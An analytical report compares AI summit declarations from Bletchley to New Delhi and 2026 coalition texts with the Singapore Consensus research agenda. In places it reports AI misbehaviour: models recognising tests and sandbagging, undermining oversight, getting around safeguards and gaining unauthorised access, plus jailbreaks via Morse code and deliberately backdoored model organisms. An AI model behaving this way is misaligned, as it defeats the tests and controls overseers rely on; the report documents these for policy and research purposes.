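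The main report of the 2026 edition does not repeat the individual-capacity sentence. This probably changes little in practice, since the contributors are still people, not states, and no government has signed. But the omission matters more than it would have in 2025, because the new edition has a conclusion that is plainly political in places. The writers argue that it is in no nation's interest to treat AI as an adversarial race between global powers, and they ask policymakers to set up reporting systems for the leading developers. An official at a safety institute might agree with all of this but have no authority to say so for the government, and readers now have to work out for themselves that the official was not speaking for it.

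Governments as such did not discuss the first edition of the Consensus until it was finished and had been public for almost three weeks. On 28 May 2025, ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations met behind closed doors in Singapore to discuss it, with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, as chair. In *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025), Teo reported that the Consensus was "acknowledged as an important document" for future conversations. This wording comes from a chair's statement, and acknowledging a document falls well short of endorsing it.

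### Why Chinese and American researchers could share a text

The Singapore meeting took place less than three months after the United States declined to sign the Paris summit statement. Tegmark told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise. Xue, of Tsinghua, called the result "a promising sign" in a time of geopolitical fragmentation.

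Contributors to a shared research agenda speak for themselves, so they can agree on a problem without their governments having to settle what it implies. For example, if a researcher at Tsinghua and another at Anthropic both think that current tests cannot rule out dangerous abilities in an AI model, they can jointly list this as a research problem. If their governments were negotiating the same sentence, each would ask what it implied, such as whether inspectors would need access to its companies' models, and whether the other side would use the text against it later.

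The writers also looked for topics on which rivals lose little by cooperating. They call these "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. In 2025 they wrote that it may be in a country's interest to tell others that a new system could help criminals, but that even in these areas, methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share. Tegmark similarly said that the companies could share their safety concerns without sharing their "secret sauce".

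Personal trust probably helped, because several of the organisers had been discussing AI safety across the Pacific for well over a year before the first Singapore meeting. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell started a separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in October 2023. Three of them were on the Singapore planning committee in 2025, and all four were on the steering committee in 2026.

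The Consensus is not good evidence for Tegmark's further claim to Davies that governments and technology firms agree on AI safety because it is in everyone's interest. The rule that let the researchers agree also stopped them from speaking for anybody else. Some of them were not independent of the state. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua are public institutions, and their staff would probably have stayed away if Beijing had objected to the meeting, so their presence shows at most that the Chinese authorities tolerated it.

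### Objections to the process

The people who wrote the Consensus were invited by its organisers, not elected, and neither edition explains how the organisers chose them. The overlap with the International Dialogues suggests that researchers who already worried about severe risks had a strong influence on the text, and a conference run by sceptics might have produced a different list. Defenders can reply that a research agenda binds nobody, so it does not need the mandate that a law needs, and that readers can follow the references and judge each proposal on its merits. The organisers have also opened the process a little by letting anybody working in the field apply to join a workshop on what the next edition should change, according to Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and Singapore AI Safety Hub's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. Applicants did not need to know the 2025 text, though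 the hosts had to approve each registration, and 38 people were due to attend. These points are a reasonable defence of the individual proposals, but they give less support to the words "global" and "consensus" in the title, because those are claims about who agrees and so depend on who took part.

Contributors also come from few countries. In 2026 they came from 13, while 87 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* acknowledges in its conclusion that its writers drafted it in English and represented only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. One defence of the small number of countries is that only a few do much research on the most capable models. But people elsewhere may notice problems that those researchers miss, such as safeguards that work in English and fail in other languages. IMDA officials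 argued in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that research should take account of regional needs, and described an exercise that tested models for Southeast Asian languages and values. The 2026 edition lists safety tests in many languages as an open problem, so such topics can be included even when few countries take part.

Singapore seems to want wider participation. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), the minister said that few countries shape frontier AI while many societies will feel its effects. She also welcomed the UN Development Programme, which was helping to connect the discussions with the UN's dialogue on AI governance. But inviting more countries may not be enough. In *Closing remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, delivered at a UN panel, she noted that countries without large AI research sectors need help to engage with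 the technical evidence at all.

The host country also influences the agenda. Singapore wants to be an AI hub but cannot outspend larger countries, so it offers trust instead, and Teo called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". The introductions to both editions reflect this aim. They present safety research as a way to help people "embrace AI with confidence" and to leave "maximal space for innovation", and Teo's summary of the ministers' roundtable uses almost identical phrases. A host that wanted to slow AI down would have written a different introduction. The influence is harder to find in the research chapters. The 2026 edition calls for systems that would let outside authorities see how companies use their most capable models internally, which may not help Singapore attract those companies. The many sources from other countries also limit the host's influence, since people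 who had written about a topic would notice if it were missing.

Both editions leave out research on AI policy. This makes agreement easier, because researchers who disagree about whether governments should license AI models can still agree that the tests for those models are poor. The 2025 edition calls technical work "necessary but not sufficient", and the 2026 edition calls it "far from sufficient". The 2026 conclusion says that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some prominent incidents of the past year, and that market incentives had not been enough to prevent them. If so, policy research would be useful for finding out which rules or incentives make companies apply the methods that already exist. The 2026 edition partly addresses this with research on how companies' internal processes lead to weak safeguards, but it does not cover what governments should require.

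A research agenda that includes everybody's topic may not set priorities. Song and colleagues tried to be "inclusive of both terminology and research topic suggestions". They had little incentive to leave topics out, since adding a paragraph took little effort and omitting one could annoy a contributor. Researchers can reach agreement by lengthening the list, much as diplomats often do by weakening a sentence, but a longer list is less useful to a funder who can pay for only a few projects.

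Before the 2026 meeting, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, the minister said she hoped the meeting would update which research areas should come first. The new edition of the agenda gives more guidance than the last. Each chapter opens with recent developments and the research they make urgent, and the writers suggest that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within months. But they do not rank the topics or estimate what each would cost. In the conclusion, they report a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities" and, two sentences later, that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the objectives. The contributors may have agreed on what belonged on the list but not on its order. Settling the order would have required a further procedure, such as a vote or a scoring exercise, and neither edition describes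 one.

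## What does each kind of text say about research?

In the summit texts, governments support safety research in general terms and rarely name anything a scientist could start work on. At Bletchley, for example, they asked for "tools for safety testing" without giving further detail. The two Singapore editions consist mostly of specific research problems. The scientists in Singapore described what current tests miss and which new methods might find it.

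### What governments wrote

The Bletchley Declaration explains most fully why governments want research. It says that the abilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and that a deeper understanding of the risks is "especially urgent".

The signatories then set out an agenda in two parts. In the first, which is scientific, governments would identify the risks that concern several of them, build a shared understanding from evidence, and keep it current as models improve. The second part covers national policy and lists research alongside evaluation metrics, testing tools and the technical skills of the public sector. The signatories hoped to provide "the best science available for policy making" through the international research network on frontier safety. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern,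 but did not pose a research question.

The leaders who met in Seoul six months later devoted a whole annex to the subject, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its main content is in five clauses:

- **2.1:** Policy needs a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible" body of evidence, and international coordination helps to produce it.
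- **2.2:** The governments intend to use shared assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, to guide their policies.
- **2.3:** They want their technical methods to be compatible, so that one country's test results mean something in another.
- **2.4:** They list steps that "may" follow. They could strengthen each other's research and testing, share information about models, monitor harms and incidents, create tests and data sets together, set up shared technical resources, and promote research security.
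- **2.5:** They intend to coordinate in order to "maximise efficiency, define priorities, report progress", make their work more rigorous and promote international standards.

The leaders stated an intention to define priorities but did not set any. Their annex explains how national institutes might work together, but not what they should study first. Its wording commits nobody to much, but it could help an institute head who wants to share a test with colleagues abroad and needs to show that the government approves in principle.

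The Paris statement of February 2025 (not the Paris Declaration of November 2026) has one short paragraph on trust and safety, and that paragraph does not mention research. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories write that society will benefit from AI only if trust and safety advance. They praise the two earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

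The same governments were more specific about research on other effects of AI. They supported a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, and welcomed another, with the International Energy Agency, to study AI's energy use.

One sentence in the New Delhi declaration resembles a weaker version of the Bletchley sentence about understanding. In 2023, the Bletchley signatories called it "especially urgent" to deepen understanding of "potential risks". In the 2026 text posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, it "remains important" to deepen understanding of "potential security aspects". The rest of that paragraph, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", recognises the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. The New Delhi signatories did not describe the technical solutions. In a second paragraph, they recognised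 the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for "technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices".

The declaration also has a section headed "Science", which is about using AI to do research in other fields. The signatories want to remove barriers to research infrastructure, and they take note of a network that would connect institutions using AI for science. The section does not discuss research on the safety of AI itself.

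### What the scientists wrote

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) divided the first Singapore Consensus into three areas, which roughly follow the life of an AI system.

*Risk assessment* is the study of how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. One open problem is how to let outside auditors test a model thoroughly without exposing the developer's secrets. Ideally, the auditors could not directly access the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the developer could not find out exactly which tests they ran. Another problem is that a model can score well on a benchmark because of features of the test rather than the ability the test is supposed to measure.

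*Development* covers methods for building systems that behave as intended. The scientists borrowed a sequence from engineering: specify what the system should do, build it, and check that it works as specified. Each step has its own problems. At the specification step, for example, a chatbot trained to say things that users approve of may learn to flatter them. For the checking step, the scientists suggest "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to see whether a safety method can find it.

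*Control* covers what people can do once a system is running. Its topics include off-switches, ways to spot malicious users, computer chips that can report what is running on them, and the harder problem of supervising systems that might try to evade supervision. The chapter ends with a single paragraph on *societal resilience*, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI.

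In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area. They argued that the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The new chapter covers monitoring how AI spreads and how people use it, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify which agent took an action online. Other proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching vulnerable software faster.

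The executive summary also lists three updated priorities. The first is misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. The second is *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify, and whose safeguards users can remove. The scientists estimated that these were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The third is AI that undermines tests or human oversight, which is a worse problem because developers increasingly use AI to check other AI.

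The scientists also removed some topics. The 2025 edition has entries on corrigibility (whether a powerful system would let people correct it or shut it down) and on preventing rivals from training a model to imitate a closed one. The main 2026 report has no entry on either, and its section on measurement has shrunk to remarks on benchmarks and testing methods. The scientists did not explain these changes, so a funder can't infer from a topic's absence that the problem has been solved.

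The note near the front of the new edition sorts the research by policy area instead of by technique. Its seven areas are:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models
- loss of control, including the oversight of AI systems that help to develop other AI systems

Each area begins with what is at stake and then lists research topics, with references to the relevant chapters. An official who works on child protection can learn that the science is "comparatively mature" and that the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. The official might reasonably spend money on getting companies to use existing filters before paying for new ones. The scientists introduce the note by calling the Consensus a scientific consensus and "not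 a policy document". That is fair for the research chapters, but the scientists wrote the note to inform research funding, standards and international coordination, so they clearly wanted to influence policy.

A companion report on AI agents is closer to a manual. It sets out ten principles, such as *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. For each principle, the report explains who should do what and gives examples from industry. OpenAI's coding agents, for instance, work in isolated environments with network access off by default. The report warns that practice in this field is immature and that its own findings are exploratory.

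### An example: testing for dangerous abilities

Researchers test a model for dangerous abilities to find out whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon, or cause such harm on its own. One method is an *uplift study*, in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help, others attempt it without, and the researchers compare how well the two groups do.

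A reassuring result from a test for a dangerous ability is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to find the instructions that bring it out. The model may also have detected that it was being tested and performed worse than it could. Better tests would have to distinguish these cases.

In the Bletchley Declaration, the UK government and its co-signatories said that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, including by testing them. They also encouraged companies to be open about their plans to measure harmful abilities. A science ministry could cite these passages to justify a budget for testing, but the laboratory that received the money would still have to work out which abilities to test for and how.

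The Seoul leaders' annex, as published by the UK government, adds the "exchange or joint creation of evaluations, data sets and associated criteria, where appropriate". Two safety institutes could use this to build a test together and agree on what counts as a dangerous result. The annex does not name any dangerous abilities, but ministers named two in their own statement the next day.

The Paris statement has nothing on testing models. The nearest mention is the word "audit", in a long list of subjects for projects under the public interest AI scheme. The statement's praise for earlier summits is the only support it offers a laboratory that wants to build tests for dangerous abilities.

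The New Delhi declaration mentions benchmarks, which the Trusted AI Commons would make available for everyone to use and adapt. Laboratories could also contribute their own. Open benchmarks would work well for testing whether a model gives reliable answers in Tamil or Swahili, but less well for testing dangerous abilities. Song and colleagues advise keeping test materials secure so that developers cannot game the tests, and publishing detailed questions about weapons could itself be risky.

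**Singapore, 2025.** Song and colleagues cover the subject in about 280 words. They list abilities to look for, including psychological manipulation, AI research, and knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. They also distinguish what a model can do from how inclined it is to do it, since both affect the chance of harm.

The scientists admit that current tests cannot rule out that a system has a given harmful ability. They mention one system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. From this they derive two research problems, which are how to bring out harmful abilities more reliably and how to detect rare or suppressed abilities efficiently.

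A funder could turn either problem into a call for proposals. A laboratory could start on the second by training a model to hide an ability and then comparing how quickly different methods find it. This would be one use of the model organisms that the same document describes elsewhere.

**Singapore, 2026.** Bengio and colleagues kept both problems and added a third, which is to develop practical thresholds for when an ability makes a model too risky for a particular use. They also cited more worrying evidence. Frontier models had overtaken experts with PhDs at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, and some developers said they could no longer rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities in their models. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

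The new edition also has a separate entry on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test and change its behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Bengio and colleagues suggest removing cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour while the test runs.

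Some of the scientists' advice could be used immediately. They recommend that testers record which version of a system they tested, in what environment, how they tried to bring out the ability being tested and what they counted as success. They also note that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave. Testers can get closer to the true worst case by using a version that has not been trained to refuse requests, giving the model tools, or slightly altering its internal weights. With an open-weight model, testers should also try retraining it for harm, because a criminal could do the same, but such testing is still uncommon.

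The companion report extends this to agents. In its division of work, developers build test environments, the organisations that deploy an agent decide how much autonomy to allow it, and outside evaluators then check the agent under realistic conditions. One of the report's examples is Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which an AI agent sets up situations for the model under test. Other models then score the transcripts and pass the most concerning ones to people. Britain's AI Security Institute has used Petri in its testing, and a small laboratory could try it too.

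The 2026 edition therefore gives a laboratory research problems, a testing procedure and at least one working tool. It does not give a funder a threshold for how reliable a test must be before a government or company depends on it, partly because the scientists count such thresholds among the unsolved problems.

### Length, topics and wording

The figures below come from a hand count. For the summit texts, the count leaves out titles and lists of signatories, and for New Delhi also the section headings. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", and "safety" includes proper names such as "AI Safety Institutes" but not "safe". Deciding what is a separate research topic takes some judgement. For the summit texts, the topic count includes any distinct subject on which governments supported safety research or related technical work, even if they did not call it research. For the Singapore editions,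 it includes the numbered sections in the table of contents but not smaller subdivisions.

The Singapore editions are too long to count words reliably by hand, so their last two columns cover only the passages on testing for dangerous abilities, excluding citations. These passages are about 280 words long in the 2025 edition and 300 in the 2026 edition.

| Text | Length | Safety research topics | "Safety" | "Risk" |
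|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | About 1,135 words | 3: frontier risks, evaluation metrics, testing tools | 12 | 18 |
| Seoul annex, 2024 | About 430 words | 3: what models can and cannot do, harms and incidents, tests and data sets | 14 | 1 |
| Paris, 2025 | About 800 words | 2: information integrity, transparency | 4 | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 890 words | 2: security, shared benchmarks and tools | 0 | 0 |
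| Singapore, 2025 | 29 pages | 13 sections | 0 (one passage) | 3 (one passage) |
| Singapore, 2026 | 42 pages, plus 30 on agents | 13 sections | 1 (one passage) | 1 (one passage) |

About one word in thirty in the Seoul annex is "safety", while "risk" appears only once. The leaders wrote about how to organise a science and said little there about the dangers that made it necessary. At Bletchley, governments devoted more of their text to the dangers.

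Word counts can mislead, however. The 2025 Singapore passage on dangerous abilities is obviously about safety but does not contain the word. The zeros for New Delhi would therefore prove little on their own. The stronger evidence is that its two paragraphs on secure and trusted AI do not identify any harm that research should help to prevent.

### Why the level of detail differs

Much of the difference comes from the texts' different purposes. The UK government (2023) announced that the Bletchley agreement established a "shared understanding" of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and of the need for governments to work together. Governments could reach that understanding by naming broad dangers, and a list of methods for eliciting hidden abilities would have added little. By the New Delhi summit, the focus had shifted away from safety, as Brookings described, so safety research was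 less relevant to the host's goals.

The Singapore organisers wanted researchers and funders to use their text. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from the host government described the text's core objective as a "practical, shared research agenda" that identifies critical technical areas. General support for testing would not have met that aim, because researchers need to know what existing tests fail to do.

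General wording also lasts longer. Evaluation awareness received a passing remark in the first Singapore edition and its own entry as a problem in the second, only 14 months later. If governments had negotiated a detailed list in 2025, they would already have needed to renegotiate it. The phrase "tools for safety testing", which they agreed in 2023, still covers the new testing methods that the scientists proposed in 2026.

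Purpose explains the Seoul statement less fully. A small group of governments agreed its annex, which was about scientific cooperation, so a short list of research problems would have fit there. The leaders may have expected their safety institutes to write one later, since the leaders said they intended to define priorities. Singapore's was one of these governments, and a year later it hosted the scientists who produced such a list, though the annex had not given that task to Singapore or to scientists speaking for themselves.

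## Why do governments sign or refuse?

A government may refuse to sign a summit statement its officials spent months negotiating, or sign one it had almost no part in writing. The decision depends on the wording, but also on the host, the other signatories and the last election at home. The strength of the wording explains only part of why the United States signed the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi texts, refused to sign in Paris in 2025, and did not sign two more texts in autumn 2026.

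Any count of signatories needs a date, because hosts keep adding names after they release a text.

| Text | Count at or near release | Other counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (1 November 2023) | New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024) | | Signed | Not on the list |
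| Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU (22 May 2024) | | Signed | Not on the list |
| Paris statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (11 February 2025) | 61 countries and regional blocs, in a count made after the summit | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration | 86 countries and 2 organisations (21 February 2026) | More than 70 (20 February); about 91 (12 March) | Signed | Signed |
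| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission (21 September 2026) | 21 countries and the Commission (22 September) | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 6 countries and 10 companies (9 November 2026) | 9 countries and 9 companies (10 November) | Not on the list | Not on the list |

### Bletchley and Seoul

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls the Bletchley text the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. Neither country gave up much to sign it. They agreed that frontier AI could be dangerous and that governments should study the dangers together, but they did not have to pass a law or let foreign inspectors into a laboratory. Governments addressed the more sensitive subject of testing new models in a separate session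 and a separate text, both without China.

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, compares Bletchley's 29 signatories with only 11 in Seoul, mostly from the West. The figure of 11 covers only the leaders' declaration, so it is not evidence that support collapsed in the six months between the summits. The ten countries on the declaration are the same ten that had joined the Bletchley session on testing. China's absence therefore probably reflects the choice of a small group rather than a Chinese refusal to sign.

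Ministers from 27 countries and the EU supported the separate statement the next day, almost as many as at Bletchley. China is not on that list either, and this time the group was too large for its size to explain why. Beijing may have disliked the wording or seen little to gain from a follow-up meeting chaired by two American allies.

### The refusals in Paris

Two countries' refusals to sign the Paris AI summit statement dominated the news in February 2025, but many more countries were missing from the list of signatories. According to CSIS, the summit drew participants from more than 100 countries, but the list Canada published has only 58. Some of the others may have been represented only by companies or researchers, and some ministries may not have obtained approval in time. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was there, reports that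 several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign, but hardly anybody asked them why.

The British government gave reasons for not signing. According to CSIS, a spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". This is a fair description of a text with one short paragraph on trust and safety. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is hardly clearer on either subject. The United States endorsed that declaration too. In 2025 Britain may have been reluctant to sign a text that its closest ally was rejecting, three weeks into a new American presidency. The spokesperson did not say this, and the only evidence for it is the pattern of signatures.

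The American government never published its reasons, so most accounts rely on the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) quotes Vance's warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and not become a tool for censorship. He complained that the EU's laws on online content and privacy cost small companies too much. He added that countries that bought cheap technology from authoritarian states were "chaining" themselves to a master that would infiltrate their infrastructure.

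Vance's speech mostly attacked EU laws that the Paris statement neither created nor strengthened, so it is poor evidence of which sentences in the statement the administration objected to, though it is good evidence of the administration's attitude. Still, signing a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI on the same day as that speech would have been awkward.

Second-hand accounts describe more specific objections. CSIS writes that Washington "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The most precise claim is that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's effects on the environment or the United Nations. RUSI attributes this claim to a report in The Times of London on the first day of the summit. The report concerns private diplomacy, and RUSI cites no American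 document or named official to support it.

If The Times was right about the three American conditions, France met only one. The published statement does not mention existential risk, but its title refers to sustainability and the planet, and the signatories reaffirm plans for a dialogue and a scientific panel at the UN. Leaving out existential risk may not have been a deliberate concession, since the draft that leaked before the summit was already almost identical to the final text.

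The timing also made refusal more likely. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, ten days before the date on the leaked draft, so France had negotiated much of the text while Joe Biden was president. Davies notes in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that the new administration had already rescinded some of its predecessor's initiatives on AI safety. The administration disliked the vocabulary of the nearly finished statement, but changing it would have meant reopening negotiations with several dozen governments, while refusing required none.

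China had clear reasons to sign, although Hallam reports that its signature surprised some observers. The statement required little of China, and by signing, Beijing could appear more cooperative than Washington. During the drafting, officials had also given more prominence to the UN, where China has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and less to the OECD, to which China does not belong.

### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

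A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser and head of the American delegation in New Delhi, sounded no more enthusiastic about international agreements than Vance had. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) argues that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. Kratsios accused the UN's dialogue on AI of maintaining an atmosphere of fear, and called climate and equity "obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucratic control. He also warned other governments not to join initiatives that were "purely symbolic" or that required them to give up control over their own affairs.

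Taken literally, that warning would rule out almost every summit declaration. The United States endorsed this one anyway.

Brookings explains the endorsement mainly by the wording. The declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, which a government can accept while opposing binding international rules and new institutions to enforce them. India's final text also lacks some of the reported obstacles from Paris. It does not use the word "inclusive", and it addresses the environment largely through energy efficiency, which an administration hostile to climate policy can treat as a way to save money.

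The Americans also wanted to sell AI abroad, which gave them good reason not to snub the summit's host, especially one as large as India. Kratsios told the summit that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms were outside the United States. He promoted a programme to export American chips, models and cloud services, and announced several additions to it. Partner countries' own AI companies could join the export packages, several public lenders would help poorer countries pay, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help people use the technology.

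Washington also obtained a text closer to its own views. On 20 February, the United States and India issued a separate declaration, agreeing to pursue an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), an AFP report. This declaration made it easier for Washington to sign the broader summit statement, since nobody could take India's wording for the full American position.

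These motives are difficult to separate. The United States probably would not have signed without the soft wording, since it had refused to sign in Paris despite wanting good relations with France. But the soft wording only removed an objection, and trade gave the United States a reason to sign.

India's priority by then was the number of signatories. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, delayed the statement's release by a day to gather more names, although the wording was already settled. Analysts thought the summit's broad focus made concrete commitments unlikely, eNCA reported. A large number of signatories was therefore the clearest success available to India, the first developing country to host the series. Vaishnaw hoped for 80, about a third more than Paris had attracted.

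A longer list may also help to recruit hesitant governments, because a country's absence is more noticeable on a list of 90 than on a list of 20, and the country may have to explain it. The list kept growing after the release, and by 12 March Brookings counted 91 countries and international organisations on it alongside the United States, including China and the rest of the G7.

### Two coalition texts in autumn 2026

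In the autumn, smaller groups of governments issued two texts outside the summit series. These are *coalition texts*, which their sponsors offer to whoever is willing to sign. A government that dislikes the wording can decline to sign, so the sponsors do not have to weaken it.

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched the first. Warnings from inside the AI industry, including one by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, had alarmed Støre. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

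Five days later, the two leaders published the appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish press release, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives the number of countries as 20. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

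*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries were on the list by the next day. It names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees.

The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They then made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
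- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

No summit declaration had asked for mandatory testing before release or for an institution with a role in verification. But the leaders only "call for" these measures. None of the 20 countries promises to make testing mandatory in its own law, and they ask the UN only to "explore" an institution. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are in the United States and China, so the leaders were largely asking for restrictions on other countries' industries, which made it easier to make bold requests.

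Some of the governments that didn't sign probably had no objection to the subject. A government that plans to lead an initiative may prefer not to be the twenty-second to sign someone else's. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that same week that Britain wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its coming presidency of the G20. France published its own text seven weeks later, and Britain and Japan had joined it by the following day.

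The French text came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers took part, many of them by video. The Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands' version is titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

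The list of signatories changed overnight. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), released on the day of the meeting, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. A note on the Canadian page says the list "is being updated". The next morning, the Government of the Netherlands listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Its list had nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI, and no civil society organisations. On the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still reported six countries.

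The wording was not quite final on the first day either. In the Canadian copy, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The French and Dutch copies add "verification" to that list.

Unlike the Call, the Paris Declaration contains promises by its signatories. Some promises apply only to governments or only to companies. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that others can compare them, and to create a public repository. The repository might hold benchmarking tools, stress-test results, and protocols for *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Developers commit to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and promise mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training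 and internal use". Governments commit to offer safe channels for whistleblowers, including company employees.

Other passages are weaker than they appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets in a few chosen evaluators may not have to change anything. The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information and early warnings about incidents, but on the details they only "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The promise to publish evaluation results is much firmer.

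Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. France obtained the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Because companies could sign as well as states, the declaration covers some of the leading American developers without their government.

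### Does wider agreement mean weaker text?

Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, a critic of the 2025 Paris statement, told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, looking for "the smallest common denominator often leads to a very weak statement". She thought "sustainable" and "inclusive" were meaningless without a shared understanding of the words, and that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

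The argument follows from diplomatic consensus, under which each additional government is one more that could object. The record since 2023 appears to fit. The New Delhi text lists the most governments and does not identify any harm that safety research should prevent, while the Paris Declaration lists the fewest and contains some of the most specific promises.

Governments do sometimes support detailed or blunt statements. In Seoul, the ministers' statement was more detailed than the leaders' declaration, yet it had more than twice as many supporting governments. The Bletchley declaration described catastrophic harm more plainly than any later summit statement, and both the United States and China endorsed it. Ministers can go into detail that leaders leave out, and a host that wants to discuss danger will write a different draft from one that wants to discuss access to AI.

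The number of names on a statement also overstates how many parties could have objected to it. The European Commission negotiated for the EU and all its member states, which make up nearly half of Canada's list for Paris. If they count as one negotiator, Paris had about 33 parties and New Delhi about 62. Even these counts are too high, because governments that join after the text has closed cannot weaken it. India gave up no content to get the names that Vaishnaw collected on the last day in New Delhi.

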